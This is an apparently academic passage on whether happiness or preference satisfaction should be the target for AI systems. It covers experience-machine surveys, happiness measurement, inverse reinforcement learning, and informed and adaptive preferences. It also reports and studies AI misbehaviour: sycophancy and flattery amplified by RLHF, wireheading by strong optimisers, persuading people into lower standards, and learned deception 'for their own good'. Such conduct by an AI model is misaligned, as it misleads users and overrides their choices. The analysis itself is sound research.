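Most of the dispute is about the third step. If people refuse because they distrust the machine or dislike change, their refusal is weak evidence that reality matters. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the case. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. In one version their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and in another they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

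Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave some first-year students Nozick's case and others a case about a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all of his best experiences, and must now choose permanently between life inside and outside it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, used the Boris case but made the two lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked people in the United States whether they themselves should plug in, and told some of them that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines.

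| Experiment | Case | People asked | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life is prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life is Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, machine much more enjoyable | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, both lives equally happy | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers | Plugging in oneself | 140 | 42% |
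| Weijers | The same, family and friends already plugged in | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they are used to, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still attributes refusals to enter the machine to psychological factors such as risk aversion. But his original groups were very small, and someone who would rather stay in a pleasant machine than go to prison may still value reality a good deal. Reversing the scenario also replaces one bias with another, because the machine is now the familiar option.

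The Boris case avoids that problem, and the results suggest that attachment to the familiar only partly explains why people reject the machine. According to Weijers, support for the machine rose by about 40 points between Nozick's case and the Boris case. Removing irrelevant details accounted for 16 of these points, while choosing for a stranger and neutralising the status quo accounted for 12 each.

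Many of the refusals to enter Nozick's experience machine also had little to do with the value of reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who refused gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as fear that the machine would malfunction. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people. Philosophers do not seem to be much better at imagining the case as described. Among those who chose reality in a study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople misimagined the case in some way.

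But Rowland points out that a majority for the more enjoyable machine does not show that hedonism is true. Someone can think that reality is good for Boris but that a lot of extra pleasure is better for him. When the pleasure was equal, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they could not answer "equally good", which is what a hedonist believes. The missing option matters less than it seems, because Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

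A better objection to Rowland's test is that Boris loses nothing by choosing reality, so anyone even slightly unsure about hedonism should choose it, just in case. The result shows only that people give reality some weight, not how much. In the other cases, many people were willing to give up reality for pleasure or to avoid being left alone. Happiness therefore looks like an incomplete target, but perhaps not a hopeless one.

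Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked people about a pill that gives pleasure, which is closer to what a real system might offer than an experience machine is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of people in their study favoured the pleasurable option when it was a machine and 53 per cent when it was a pill. The pill makes a person feel better without changing what she perceives. She still has her real job and friends, so she is choosing between pleasure and having feelings that suit her situation, rather than between pleasure and reality.

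### Does contact with reality matter?

*Experience Machine* (2016) sets out a reading of Nozick on which reflecting on the machine reveals that hedonism is false and that well-being includes some connection with reality. On this reading, he was not inferring anything from people's choices, so surveys of those choices are irrelevant to his claim. But then someone who reflects on the machine and sees neither of these things has no reason to change her mind.

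Other critics directly attack the idea of contact with reality. They say it could mean either making a difference to the real world or having experiences that represent it accurately. They argue that counting either one towards well-being would imply differences in well-being where there are none.

Two examples cast doubt on whether accurate beliefs and making a difference improve a person's well-being in themselves. In the first, two people on a hillside enjoy looking at different stars, one of which burned out long ago, though its light is still arriving. The person looking at that star is mistaken about what is out there, but it would be strange to say that he is having a worse evening. In the second, two retired teachers believe, with equal confidence and on equal evidence, that their old lessons still help people. A flood in another country has drowned one teacher's former pupils, and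 he will never hear of it. The flood is a disaster for the pupils, but many people would deny that it makes his retirement worse.

These cases count against the claim that reality always matters, but they do not show that it never does. A critic of hedonism can say that being right matters for things at the centre of a person's life, such as whether his wife loves him, but not for a distant star. The teacher's case is harder to answer, because his pupils may well have been at the centre of his life.

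People's intuitions about whether events they never experience can affect how well their lives go are unstable. Weijers remarks that non-philosophers answer confidently when he asks them this question, then often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs.

### What the scores measure

Even a hedonist has to measure happiness, usually by asking people to rate their own. But people may change how they use the scale, as Ana may have done. If someone always gives 5 to a typical day, her score will return to 5 after she loses her job, once days without work become typical, whether or not she feels as good as before.

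Another problem is that which group has the higher average happiness can depend on how we score the answers. Suppose everyone in one town is "fairly happy", while in another 60 per cent are "not very happy" and 40 per cent are "very happy". If we score the answers 1, 2 and 3, from least to most happy, the first town averages 2 and the second 1.8. But the answers give only the order of the three levels, not the distances between them. If "very happy" should score 5, the second town averages 2.6 and is the happier of the two. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made this kind of reversal the centre of a general criticism of happiness research in 2019.

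If one town has both fewer people giving the lowest answer and more giving the highest, no choice of numbers for the three answers would reverse the ranking. The ranking could still be wrong, because each answer covers a range of happiness and people who say they are "very happy" may differ a great deal. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer have proposed using how quickly people answer to find out where they fall within that range.

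People may also misreport how they feel. Andreoni and colleagues looked for this by asking each person two questions about the same event. People in a relationship imagined that it ended within the next week, then rated from 1 to 7 how happy they would feel two months later and said what they would answer if a survey asked them then. People who had recently been through a break-up answered the same two questions about the past. Other participants answered about bereavement or work.

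The 466 people who imagined a break-up expected to overstate their happiness by 0.57 points on average. Nearly half expected to overstate it, and only 13 per cent expected to understate it. Among 90 people who had broken up with someone, the average was similar, at 0.61. The average was 0.49 for an imagined bereavement and about zero for a promotion.

Asking people both questions may have led them to invent a difference, so Andreoni and colleagues varied which question came first. When they used only each person's first answer, the gap for imagined break-ups was 0.73, so the contrast between the questions did not create the gap.

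They also tested whether people can predict their own dishonesty. They paid 202 people ten cents for every head they reported in ten coin flips. Honest reports would average 5, but the actual reports averaged 5.59. Another 212 people, who only said what they would report, averaged 5.57. The match is impressive, but lying for a few cents is not the same as hiding unhappiness.

The misreporting weakens the earlier argument about forecasts because it could account for 40 to 51 per cent of the apparent forecasting error for break-ups, and 22 to 35 per cent for bereavement. A substantial error remains, so people seem to recover better than they expect, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

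If people hide their unhappiness after a loss but report the benefit of money accurately, a procedure that compares the two will allocate too little to bereaved people. A bias that raised everyone's score equally would not cause this problem. The best general reply to worries about measurement is that an error matters only if it differs between the options being compared, and a randomised trial can cancel out many of these differences. But a trial cannot cancel out an error that the treatment itself causes, as when a counselling programme teaches people to give higher ratings.

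### Learned well-being functions

A system could learn to predict how happy an outcome would make people, instead of surveying them after every decision. *Happiness*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, describes two early attempts. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues trained a language model on written scenarios from a dataset called ETHICS. In 2022, researchers trained a model to rank video clips by how pleasant viewers found them.

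People ranked the ETHICS scenarios by pleasantness, and the model learned to give each scenario a score, *W*, with higher scores for more pleasant scenarios. If two scenarios' scores differ by *d*, the model's predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*).

The textbook gives the model's scores for a trolley problem in which a train is heading towards three people and a lever would divert it towards one. "I pull the lever" scored −4.6 and "I don't pull the lever" scored −7.9. The difference of 3.3 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 96 per cent that people would rank pulling the lever higher. This prediction about people's ranking does not mean that the model had added up the well-being of the people on the tracks.

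The scores have no natural zero either, because adding 10 to all of them would leave every prediction the same. This affects one of the uses proposed in AI Safety, Ethics, and Society. When a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge, it told her to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. In the textbook's example, a well-being function could give this a score of −6, which would warn the system that the outcome was bad. A low score could help to filter out such advice, but someone has to decide how low is too low. In the textbook's "artificial conscience", a separate model scores the outcome of each action, and if the score falls below a set threshold, the system subtracts a penalty from the reward it expects.

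A more basic problem is that the people who ranked the scenarios were imagining them, so their rankings are forecasts of happiness. The main practical argument for measuring happiness was that people forecast it badly. A model trained on such rankings may reproduce the mistakes that self-reports were supposed to correct.

These models are now mainly of historical interest, but reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly relies on comparisons in much the same way. Its raters usually judge which answer is better rather than which would make someone happier, so a general judgement of quality has largely replaced an explicit happiness score in that line of work.

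### When a strong optimiser pursues happiness

A weak system that tried to improve people's moods might suggest a walk, put lonely people in touch with each other or help people find treatment for depression. These actions would benefit people according to nearly every theory of well-being. Suppose they raise a person's average mood by 1, 2 and 3 points. If the system later becomes able to stimulate the pleasure centres of her brain, and this adds 9 points, it will choose that instead. The system's target is still the same, but theories of well-being differ on whether this new option would make her better off.

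A system that maximised total affect would try to make every waking moment of a person's life as pleasant as possible. AI Safety, Ethics, and Society cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments, each lasting three seconds. Friends and work would be an inefficient way to make them all pleasant. Producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly is called wireheading, after the idea of running a wire into the brain.

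A hedonist may accept this conclusion. He can say that if the pleasure is real and lasts, the person has an excellent life, and that we recoil only because we picture an addict slumped in a chair. The experiments give him some support, since many people favoured the machine once the features of the case that encouraged refusal were removed. But the experiments don't support giving anyone such a life without asking them. A hedonist can oppose that too, because what is good for people is a separate question from what others may do to them, but he is then asking the system to do more than maximise happiness.

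Another hedonist may blame the measure, since the electrode might make people press a button or give high ratings without making them feel any better. The system would then have failed by hedonism's own standard, like the app that raised its average by driving away gloomy users. This is a good reply in some cases, but not when the stimulation really produces intense and lasting pleasure. A better measure of affect would then only confirm that the system had succeeded.

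Life satisfaction has a similar problem, even without surgery. If a person's life goes well whenever she judges that it does, she can make it go perfectly by deciding that it is perfect. Most people cannot change their minds at will, and someone who answers "10" on a survey may not believe it. But a persuasive enough system could make people more satisfied by talking them into lower standards, which would probably be easier than raising their incomes.

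## Preference satisfaction as the target

If a persuasive system talks a man into rating his life 10 out of 10, he may still lack the garden and the better job he wants. A system that aimed to satisfy his preferences would not count the rating as a success. The main difficulty with preference satisfaction as a target is that what people want depends on what they believe, and some of their beliefs are false.

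### Kinds of preference

Suppose Joan buys cigarettes every morning. Her revealed preferences, the ones an observer can infer from her choices, seem to favour smoking. Her stated preferences are the ones she reports when asked, and she tells her doctor that her health matters far more to her than cigarettes do. Her informed preferences are the ones she would have if somebody corrected her relevant false beliefs. Joan greatly underestimates the danger of smoking, and if she knew the real risk she would rather not smoke. Her choices are consistent with what she says, because someone who thinks cigarettes are nearly harmless can value her health above smoking and still smoke.

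People also have preferences about things other than their own lives, and Parfit's sick stranger is a reason not to count all of them towards well-being. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between welfare preferences, which concern only how an outcome affects oneself, and all-things-considered preferences, which also account for morality and other people. In the paper's example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted stories. Their answers are a fair guide to their immediate welfare, but not to whether they think such a model should exist.

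Whether a preference concerns the person's own life matters less when choosing a target than when choosing a theory of well-being. If Joan gives £50 a month to flood relief in a country she will never visit, the relief probably does not make her own life go better. But an assistant that managed her bank account and cancelled the payment for her own good would be doing its job badly. So there can be good reason for a procedure to satisfy preferences that have nothing to do with the person's own well-being.

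### The case for following preferences

Tomas would rather be a poor painter than a more cheerful accountant. A system that follows preferences leaves him painting and helps someone with the opposite preference become an accountant. Because the system defers to each person about their own life, it allows for very different ways of living, and its designer never has to decide which life is better.

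People's behaviour also provides a great deal of evidence about their preferences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring preferences from behaviour. The largest application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved the quality of routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Route choice is close to the ideal case for these methods, though, because people who travel the same roads every week know them well and soon find out if they have chosen badly.

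The argument for deferring to people is much stronger for their tastes than for their factual beliefs. Joan is the best authority on how much she enjoys a cigarette, but her doctor knows more about what it does to her lungs. Her decision to smoke depends on both her enjoyment and her beliefs about the harm, so a system that defers to the decision also defers to those beliefs.

The best-known proposal for building AI systems around preferences comes from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of inverse reinforcement learning. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate his three principles, which come to this:

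1. The machine's sole aim is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it does not know what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, ultimately, from how people behave.

The uncertainty in the second principle is a safety measure. If a machine is unsure what Joan wants, her attempt to switch it off is evidence that it is doing the wrong thing, so letting her switch it off serves its aim. It has less reason to let her if it is very sure what she wants and knows that she is irrational. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people reason imperfectly, the machine will remain under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want.

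### Four assumptions behind preference-based alignment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most work on AI alignment accepts at least two of the following theses. They object to all four.

1. People act roughly so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can represent those preferences. The objection is that people make systematic mistakes, and that some of their values have no common scale. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may not prefer either, and may not find them equally good.
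2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and judge AI systems by that standard. The objection is that an agent can rationally have no preference between some options. Others cannot exploit it as long as it never accepts an offer that it likes less than one it has already turned down. The standard also gives no guidance about which preferences are worth having.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as fully as it can. The objection is that her preferences vary with the context, depend on other people and change over time, so there may be no single set of preferences to satisfy.
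4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences. The objection is that the preferences researchers collect may not reflect anyone's welfare, and that adding them up requires comparisons between people that utility theory cannot justify.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer AI systems to follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant. Preference change, addition across people and standards for roles each raise separate questions, but the objections to the first two theses are already relevant to Joan's case.

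A desire theorist can accept most of what these critics say about rationality, because getting what you want may be good for you even if no utility function describes your wants. But a procedure that has to maximise something runs into trouble when people can't compare some of their options, and common ways of collecting data hide this. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who compare a language model's answers usually have to pick one, even if they find the answers incomparable. If they see the same pair again, they may pick the other answer. The system will then treat them as irrational, although they were only undecided. Adding an "I can't compare these" option would help.

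Systematic mistakes are harder to fix. Many systems assume that people are "noisily rational", so that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e*^(*βU*), where *U* is the option's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best option. A person with a *β* of zero chooses at random, while one with a very large *β* almost always chooses the best option. Random mistakes average out with enough data, but Joan's doesn't because she makes the same one every morning.

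### What Joan's smoking reveals

Suppose smoking is worth 10 units to Joan and getting ill would harm her by 100. The true chance that smoking will make her ill is 30 per cent, so the expected harm is 30 and she would do better not to smoke. But she thinks the chance is 5 per cent, so she puts the expected harm at 5 and smokes because that is less than 10.

Now suppose a system observes her smoking and assumes that she knows the true risk. If illness would make her worse off by *H*, she would smoke only if 10 is more than 0.3*H*, so the system concludes that *H* is less than about 33, when it is actually 100. Watching her for another ten years would only make the system more confident in its mistake.

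The mistake can also affect decisions that have nothing to do with smoking. Suppose a vaccine would reduce Joan's chance of an equally bad illness by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 10 units to her, and the time and discomfort of getting the vaccine amount to only 5, so she would want it. The system estimates that the reduction is worth 3.3 units to her at most, so it does not mention the vaccine. Joan therefore gets less help with her health, which she cares about a great deal, because she was wrong about cigarettes.

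A system that knew what Joan believed would do better. It would conclude that 10 is more than 0.05*H*, so *H* is less than 200, which is true but not very informative. It could learn more by telling her the real risk. If she then stops smoking, *H* must be more than 33, and the two observations together put it between 33 and 200. If she accepts the figure and keeps smoking, the system can reasonably conclude that she values her health at less than 33, unless she is addicted.

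In *Is Money Overrated?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026) looked for similar mistakes in decisions about work. In an online experiment, they asked 3,002 people how much a 20 per cent rise in income would increase life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, people expected an increase of 6.8 points for themselves and 5.2 for the average person. A randomly chosen group then read scientific evidence that put the effect at about one point. Afterwards, this group expected 4.2 points for themselves, compared with almost 7 in the control group. About a third of the effect on beliefs remained a month later.

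The evidence also changed what people said they would choose. Those who had read it were 0.089 standard deviations less willing to take a job with 20 per cent more pay and 20 per cent longer hours. Effects were similar in size when people traded income against commuting time or sleep, and in a real decision that each had described to an AI interviewer, though not all of these were statistically significant.

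If people work longer hours because they overestimate what the money will do for them, a system that learns from their choices will overestimate how much they care about money. But the change in choices was small, given that people's expectations for themselves fell by about two-fifths. Perhaps they also want money for other reasons, such as supporting their relatives, a possibility Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião allow for. Much of people's preference for the better-paid job may therefore be genuine. The one-point benchmark is also an average, so someone who expects a larger gain for herself may be right.

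### Why watching people is not enough

A false belief is only one explanation of Joan's smoking. She might know the risk and not care much about her health, or she might care a lot and, despite knowing the risk, be unable to stop. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions.

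They describe a person by two things. Her reward function *R* represents what she wants. Her planner *p* turns what she wants into behaviour, and includes all her reasoning, biases and errors. An observer sees only the result, *p*(*R*), which is what she does in each situation. For any behaviour and any reward function whatsoever, there is some planner that connects them. All of these accounts fit Joan equally well:

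- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and she always picks the worst option by her own lights.
- She wants nothing at all, and she would behave this way whatever she wanted.

More observation would not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what Joan would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest account would not rule out the absurd ones, which are about as simple as any account can be because they add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. A realistic account would probably be more complicated, since it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it, and their results about simplicity depend on measuring it in a reasonable programming language.

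The mistakes could be serious. If we know nothing about how people err, any policy a system follows will, under some reward function, have a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

People nevertheless constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans want and how they go wrong. They call these "normative assumptions" and say that nobody can derive them from observation alone. The result is therefore no reason to give up on learning preferences, but a designer must build in some normative assumptions to learn anything useful.

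Even an observer who knows that Joan is rational cannot separate her beliefs from her values using her behaviour alone. Rawat and Rust consider a person who can be in two states and has two options in each. They count 11 unknown quantities describing her beliefs, values and patience, but complete knowledge of her behaviour supplies only two numbers from which to work them out.

Economists often fill the gap by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate, the assumption that led to misreading Joan. One can instead assume that the values are known and infer the beliefs. Researchers did this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, to infer their beliefs about where to serve. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes similar work that uses tasks with known goals to learn how people plan. This approach would help with Joan if she reasoned poorly about probabilities in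 general, but it would not reveal that she has the wrong figure for cigarettes.

Another option is to fix the value of one action in every situation, for example by treating "do nothing" as worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the model may fit a person's behaviour perfectly but mispredict what she will do when her circumstances change. Observing her in two sufficiently different environments can also reveal her values, up to a constant. But that works only if the observer already knows how she chooses, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies.

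A person's other preferences may be more useful for identifying mistaken choices. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. If he hates anchovies, a mistake is much more likely. Similarly, Joan, who smokes, might get a flu vaccination every winter and always wear a seat belt. A system that represented why people do such things could infer that she cares about her health and that her smoking may rest on an error.

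An AI system can also model what a person believes about its actions. Someone who sees only part of what the system did will judge it by what she thinks happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) sets out when her feedback is still enough. Roughly, any two sets of values that would lead her to give the same feedback must also agree about how good each course of action really is. Someone also has to provide an accurate model of her beliefs.

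### What would Joan want if she knew?

The obvious repair is to satisfy Joan's informed preferences instead of her actual ones. The philosopher Peter Railton developed an influential theory of this kind in 1986. He held that a person's good is what a fully informed and fully rational version of her would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

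Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser theory because the informed self advises the actual one. The advice matters because the two may need different things. An informed Joan already knows the risks of smoking and has no use for a leaflet about them, but she would want the actual Joan to read it.

This handles simple cases well. If we raise Joan's estimate of the risk from 5 to 30 per cent and leave what she cares about unchanged, she no longer wants to smoke. It also explains why the lost letter was bad luck for Ana, who would have wanted the laboratory job if she had known about it.

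But Railton's adviser knows everything relevant to a person's good, including what the lives open to her would be like. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that nobody could absorb all this and remain the same person. To appreciate fully what it would be like to be a nun, a soldier or a mother of six, Joan might have to acquire some of the tastes and concerns that go with those lives. The woman she became might despise Joan's friends and favourite novels, and it is not clear why that woman's wishes should determine what is good for Joan.

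David Sobel doubted in a 1994 article that full information would produce a single answer. An Amish farmer may live contentedly in part because he has no idea what other lives are available. Someone who remembers those other lives cannot know firsthand what his life is like. She could try one life after another, but her opinion of a quiet village might depend on whether she went there before or after fighting in a war. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but it is hard to see why her reaction to such a strange experience should have special authority.

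These are serious objections to the claim that well-being consists in satisfying the preferences of a fully informed self. They are weaker against using informed preferences as a target, since no procedure could make someone fully informed. A system that advises Joan about smoking has to correct one number, and that does not make her a different person. The objections matter more if the system tries to predict whether she would want children after becoming a mother, because the experience might change what she cares about.

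Correcting only some of a person's false beliefs can lead them to make a worse decision. Suppose a man overestimates his savings by £10,000 and his debts by the same amount. The errors cancel out, so he correctly believes that he can afford a certain house. A system that corrected only his belief about his savings would put him off buying it, even though he would have fewer false beliefs than before.

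### Who decides which beliefs are false?

De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help someone smoke if she does so only because she wrongly thinks it is almost harmless. He leaves the question open. In most cases the system can tell her the risk and let her decide, which respects her choice and reveals more about what she values. But a system can't always consult the person. If it recommends treatment for an unconscious patient, it has to act on a guess about what he would want if he knew the facts.

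Guessing what someone would prefer if they were better informed is controversial when people disagree about whether the person's belief is false. Suppose a man fasts because he believes God requires it. If a system's designers are atheists and treat his belief as an error, they may conclude that his informed preference is to eat. The system would then give him what the designers would want in his place. But a system that never corrects for false beliefs will keep satisfying preferences that depend on them, such as Joan's preference for cigarettes.

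Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in the workshop paper *Position* that factual accuracy should be a fixed requirement for AI systems, and that developers should test it with forecasting scores and measures of calibration instead of users' approval. These tests suit beliefs about the risks of smoking, for which there are data, but not beliefs about what God requires, because nobody can score a forecast about that.

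They also discuss asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They think this is better than relying on immediate reactions, but warn that people's existing beliefs may still distort their answers. This approach would work well enough for Ana, who could say whether she would want a laboratory job if one existed, and the system could ask her this without claiming that she is wrong.

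A reasonable rule would be to correct a belief only if there is a way of checking it that the person herself accepts. Joan trusts her doctor's figures about everything else, so the system could correct her belief about the risk of smoking. The man who fasts accepts no comparable test of his faith, so the system would leave his belief alone. A drawback is that someone who distrusts all official statistics would keep his false beliefs about vaccines. Without some such limit, though, the system can easily substitute what we think people should want for what they would want if they were informed.

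Informed preferences do not always favour telling the truth. A runner may train harder if she overestimates her chances, and a fully informed version of her might want her to keep overestimating them. Kazeev and Phan warn that a system judged only by results could learn to deceive people for their own good, and they want to rule out such lies whatever the benefits. On a theory like Railton's, however, the runner might be better off deceived.

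### Ratings that reward agreement

AI companies rarely have data on people's informed preferences. They have ratings, which people give based on the beliefs they happen to hold. If people rate falsehoods highly, this counts against ratings as a measure but does not refute the desire theory of well-being.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for its source in about 15,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers. They estimated that people were about 6 per cent more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, as *PARROT* (2025) reports.

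Models also flatter users when giving personal advice. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports results from ELEPHANT, a test of how far models protect a user's self-image. On average, 11 models did so 45 percentage points more often than people did. In 48 per cent of cases, they supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user had taken. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) explains that a language model scores the open-ended advice, from both models and people, by checking for emotional validation, avoidance of direct guidance and acceptance of the user's premise. The 45-point gap therefore includes some kindness that misleads nobody. Supporting whichever side the user takes is more worrying, because the model's verdict depends on who is asking.

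*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that raters are less to blame than these figures imply. It examined three preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. People preferred answers that were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The size of the effect varied between datasets.

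Even a small bias can matter, because training can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the learned reward and *β* is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

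Suppose a user has a false belief, and the untrained model is equally likely to agree with it or correct it. Raters choose the agreeable answer 56 per cent of the time. In the standard model of such comparisons, this gives agreement a reward about 0.24 higher than correction. With *β* at 1, the trained model agrees with the user 56 per cent of the time, the same rate at which raters chose agreement. With *β* at 10, it agrees about 92 per cent of the time. If the untrained model had agreed only 1 per cent of the time, training with *β* at 10 would raise this to about 10 per cent, so a model that already reliably corrects the error has some protection.

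Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They had deliberately added bias to some of the data, so their experiments are better evidence of how amplification works than of how biased ordinary raters are.

One proposal penalises agreement in the reward by just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. But it defines sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so somebody still has to decide which user beliefs are false.

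Kazeev and Phan point out that people say they want accurate AI systems but reward answers that feel right to them. Hearing a falsehood repeatedly can make it seem more believable. An assistant that agrees with a user's mistake may therefore make her more confident in it, and more likely to give a high rating to the next answer that repeats it.

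## Wants and contentment shaped by deprivation or by the procedure itself

Joan would stop wanting cigarettes if she believed the true figure for the risk. But people also stop wanting things because they cannot have them, and then accurate information may make no difference. A woman who has never had fair pay may not want it, even if she knows exactly what the men beside her earn.

### The fox and the widows

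In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), made this the model for adaptive preferences, meaning preferences that people form or lower because they lack options. The fox has a false belief, because the grapes are not sour. If he had instead admitted that they were sweet but lost his appetite for them, he would have had neither a false belief nor an unmet desire for grapes.

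Elster's definition covers only people who once wanted something and stopped wanting it through a process they neither chose nor noticed. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum objects that Elster, by treating such changes as suspect, condemns a lot of healthy adjustment. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and a short man may once have dreamed of being a basketball star, but people are often better off without such hopes. She concludes that lowered wants are worrying when they concern things people have a right to, so identifying the bad cases requires an account of what those things are.

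Sen was more concerned with people who had never had the chance to want more. In one of his examples, which Nussbaum retells, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows tended to be especially badly off for food and health.

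The gap is striking, but it does not show how the widows felt. Some may have been reluctant to complain, or may have judged their health by that of other widows. If so, the survey was a poor measure of their happiness, which may have adapted much less than their answers suggest.

Nussbaum adds her own cases from India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework too. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and always would be. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She always thought the abuse was bad, but saw it as something women had to put up with.

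In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this before a government programme encouraged them to question their conditions. Afterwards they were much more discontented and demanded water, electricity and a health visitor, but they would not have chosen to go back.

### Why information may not be enough

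The women in Andhra Pradesh were partly misinformed, since they did not think of themselves as malnourished, and a doctor could have corrected that. Jayamma is a harder case for a theory of informed preferences, because she already knew what the kiln paid and who did the housework. According to Nussbaum, she lacked any sense that this wronged her.

A preference theorist could say that Jayamma was ignorant after all, because she did not know that she was entitled to equal pay. If that counts as a relevant fact, her informed preference is for equal pay. But then a system cannot work out her informed preferences until its designers have specified what people are entitled to. Following preferences was attractive partly because designers would not have to decide such things.

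### Separate arguments against happiness and preferences

The argument against happiness concerns how people feel:

1. Someone who has lived with severe deprivation for long enough may feel as good, and rate her life as highly, as someone who has not.
2. If well-being is happiness, the two are then equally well off.
3. But the deprived person is worse off.
4. So well-being is not the same thing as happiness.

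A hedonist will reject the third premise and say that adaptation is a real benefit. If two men lose the use of their legs and only one recovers his good spirits, that man is surely better off. The hedonist can also doubt that the first premise describes many real people, since hunger and exhaustion hurt even those who expect nothing better. Vasanti found the abuse painful, and a good enough measure of affect would have registered that. Her rating of her life as a whole might not have reflected the pain if she judged her life by what she thought a wife could expect.

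The argument against preferences works even if the person feels wretched:

1. People often stop wanting what they cannot get.
2. If well-being is preference satisfaction, someone who has stopped wanting a thing is no worse off for going without it.
3. So convincing Jayamma that fair pay is hopeless could do her as much good as paying her fairly.
4. It could not, so well-being is not the same thing as preference satisfaction.

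Elster also argues that if people's wants adapted completely, their preferences would give a government no reason to do one thing rather than another, because people would end up satisfied with whatever it did.

Partial adaptation is enough to distort an allocation procedure. Suppose a council can afford to repair one of two flats. Meera's has been damp for twenty years, and she no longer thinks about it. Helen's balcony became unsafe last month, and she is furious. If a repair would raise Meera's life satisfaction from 7 to 7.5 and Helen's from 5 to 7, a council that maximises the immediate gain will repair the balcony, even if the damp is ruining Meera's lungs. Ryan Briggs, who prefers capabilities to measures of happiness or preference, argues similarly that if aid donors rely on subjective measures, who gets help will depend partly on who can imagine a better future.

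### Bargains, endorsement and interference

The philosophers Harriet Baber and Serene Khader argue that many supposed adaptive preferences are sensible bargains under constraint. Jayamma may have wanted equal pay all along and kept quiet because she could have lost her job by protesting. Nobody offered her equal pay, so her behaviour shows only that she preferred unequal pay to no pay, and it would be a mistake to infer that she was content with unequal pay. On this reading she had an unmet preference, and a preference theorist can easily explain why her life was going badly.

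Nussbaum reports that Jayamma did not see her treatment as wrong, which counts against this reading. But a system that observes only choices cannot tell whether those choices reflect prudence or resignation.

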